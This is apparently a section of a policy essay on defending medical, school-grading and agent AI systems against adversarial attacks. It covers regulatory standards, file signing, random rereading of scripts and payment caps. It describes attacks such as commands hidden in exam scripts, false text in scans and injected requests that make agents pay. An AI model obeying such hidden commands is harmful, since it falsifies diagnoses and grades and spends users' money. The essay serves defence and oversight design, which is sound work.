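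In August 2026, the FDA (2026) also asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, which include VLMs that draft reports. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes a proposal to assess risk on two scales: how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. These correspond roughly to the share not caught and the severity in the harm product. Alone, they would not distinguish a device that is easy to attack from one that is hard to attack, so a regulator would also need to assess exploitability.

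### England's standards for schools

In *Generative AI*, its product safety standards for generative AI in schools and colleges, England's Department for Education asks for "robust protection" against jailbreaking and for safe operation under adversarial attacks. Under the standards, last updated in January 2026, suppliers should also test new versions before release and let administrators give users different levels of permission. The standards aren't a law in themselves, but the department expects products to meet them, and schools can use them to choose a supplier.

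The standards mention images only when discussing content filters, which should detect prohibited material in pictures as well as text. This is relevant when a pupil disguises a harmful request as a picture. The filtering section applies to products that pupils use, while the security section also applies to teachers' tools, including those that mark work. Neither section mentions commands hidden in a pupil's work, and the standards set no maximum success rate for any attack.

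Another expectation is that products for learners start with hints and show a full solution only after the pupil has made a genuine attempt. This would make an approved school tutor less useful for cheating in an exam, but a pupil could still use a general assistant on a phone.

The European, American and English documents all call for protection against attacks, but none sets a numerical threshold for attack success or mentions false text in a medical image or on an exam script. A company can therefore follow them without showing that its product passes any particular image test. Hospitals and schools that want such evidence will have to ask for it in their contracts, including which attacks were tried, how many independent images were used and how many attempts were allowed.

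### Checking scans in hospitals

Verifying where images came from reduces the share of attacked images among those a hospital's model receives. Each scanner can sign its files, and the software can refuse to send an unsigned or altered file to the model. A computer can check every signature, so this protects against an attack on one patient as well as an attack on thousands. Files without signatures, such as scans on a disc from another clinic, could go to a radiologist without an AI draft. That would take some extra time but wouldn't deny the patient a diagnosis.

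Signatures don't reveal false text that was in the image from the start, but an independent reading can, because the radiologist judges the image before seeing the model's answer. Such a reading reduces the share of such cases that go uncaught and fits Article 15, which allows developers to achieve robustness through redundancy.

Independent readings of every scan would use up much of the time the model was meant to save. A hospital could instead have radiologists independently read a random sample. If someone had tampered with 1% of scans, a sample of 300 would very probably include at least one of them, although the radiologist would still have to notice the discrepancy. A sample would probably miss an attack on a single patient, so the hospital should still have every scan read independently for decisions where a missed disease would do the most harm, such as cancer diagnosis.

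### Checking grades

An exam board can place student work in a separate field, mark it as untrusted and run a filter before grading. These measures reduce the success rate of attacks but not to zero, so the board also needs people to reread some scripts.

Random rereading can put a limit on the harm however many pupils cheat. Suppose all the cheats use the same command, and a reader who finds it once can search every stored script for it. If a share x of N scripts contains the command and the board rereads n scripts, the expected number that escape is:

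N × x × (1 − x)ⁿ

The expected number of missed scripts is small when few pupils cheat, because there are few to miss, and when many cheat, because the sample almost certainly includes one of their scripts. It is highest in between, when x is about 1/n, at about 0.37 × N/n. With 200,000 scripts and 1,000 rereadings, that is about 74 scripts. If half of the commands work and one false grade in ten takes a place from another applicant, other applicants lose about four places in this worst case, compared with 50 in the example without checks.

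This calculation is too optimistic if pupils use many different commands, because finding one wouldn't reveal the others. The board could also reread scripts where cheating would gain a pupil the most, such as those just above a grade boundary or far above the pupil's other results.

None of this helps against smart glasses, which the board has to keep out of the exam room.

### Limiting what agents can do

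Limiting an agent's permissions is more dependable than asking a user to confirm its actions, because an agent without access to payments can't make a payment, whatever the user approves. In the approval experiment, reviewers allowed between 24% and 55% of unsafe requests. Confirmation at that level would still let through a similar share of otherwise successful attacks.

Many people want an agent because it can pay for things, so developers could limit its spending instead of blocking it. With a $100 cap on each unconfirmed payment, the 80 uncaught attacks in the example would cost at most $8,000 instead of $80,000, provided that each attack could make only one payment. Because an attack might make several, the cap should apply to the total for a day or a task, and the payment software, not the model, has to enforce it.

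A cap can't protect private data, but when a task needs a hospital portal, the agent could be allowed to read the portal and blocked from sending anything out. Confirmation is then useful for the few actions that require both reading private data and sending data out, because users are more likely to read a prompt that appears once a week than one that appears every minute.

These limits don't protect a bystander whose photograph a user uploads. For that kind of misuse, the company has to rely on refusals, filters and limits on repeated attempts.

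### The cost of strict requirements

Strict requirements can keep useful tools from people who need them. The Chamber, which represents device makers, AI developers and hospitals, warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendment mostly postponed the problem. The concern is reasonable, even though the Chamber's members would profit from lighter rules.

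Suppose the model in the hospital example helps radiologists find 20 cases of serious disease a year that they would otherwise miss, while attacks cause them to miss two they would have caught. If a regulator banned the model until no attack could succeed, the hospital would miss 18 more cases a year than it does now. Making the model itself more robust can also reduce its accuracy on unaltered images, as it did with SafeMed-R1.

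However, if someone compromised the archive and altered every scan, the hospital in the example would miss about 167 diseases in a month, more than eight years' worth of the model's benefit. Signing the files could prevent much of this harm without making the model less accurate. The objection is therefore strong against a demand for near-perfect models, but much weaker against requirements to protect the files, recheck a sample of grades or cap an agent's payments.

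The Chamber also recognises that a framework can be badly calibrated "in either direction". Vague rules cause problems too, because a small company can't tell how much testing an "appropriate level" of robustness requires. A stated number of trials for each type of attack might be easier to plan for, provided regulators updated the list of attacks as new ones appeared.

Regulators can also allow a tool early and relax supervision as evidence accumulates, as Utah is doing with AI prescriptions for acne. If doctors found no serious errors in the first 100 patients, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 3%, which may be acceptable for a skin cream but not for a cancer diagnosis. Most of those patients would also be honest, so the state should have testers submit misleading photographs before it relaxes the checks.
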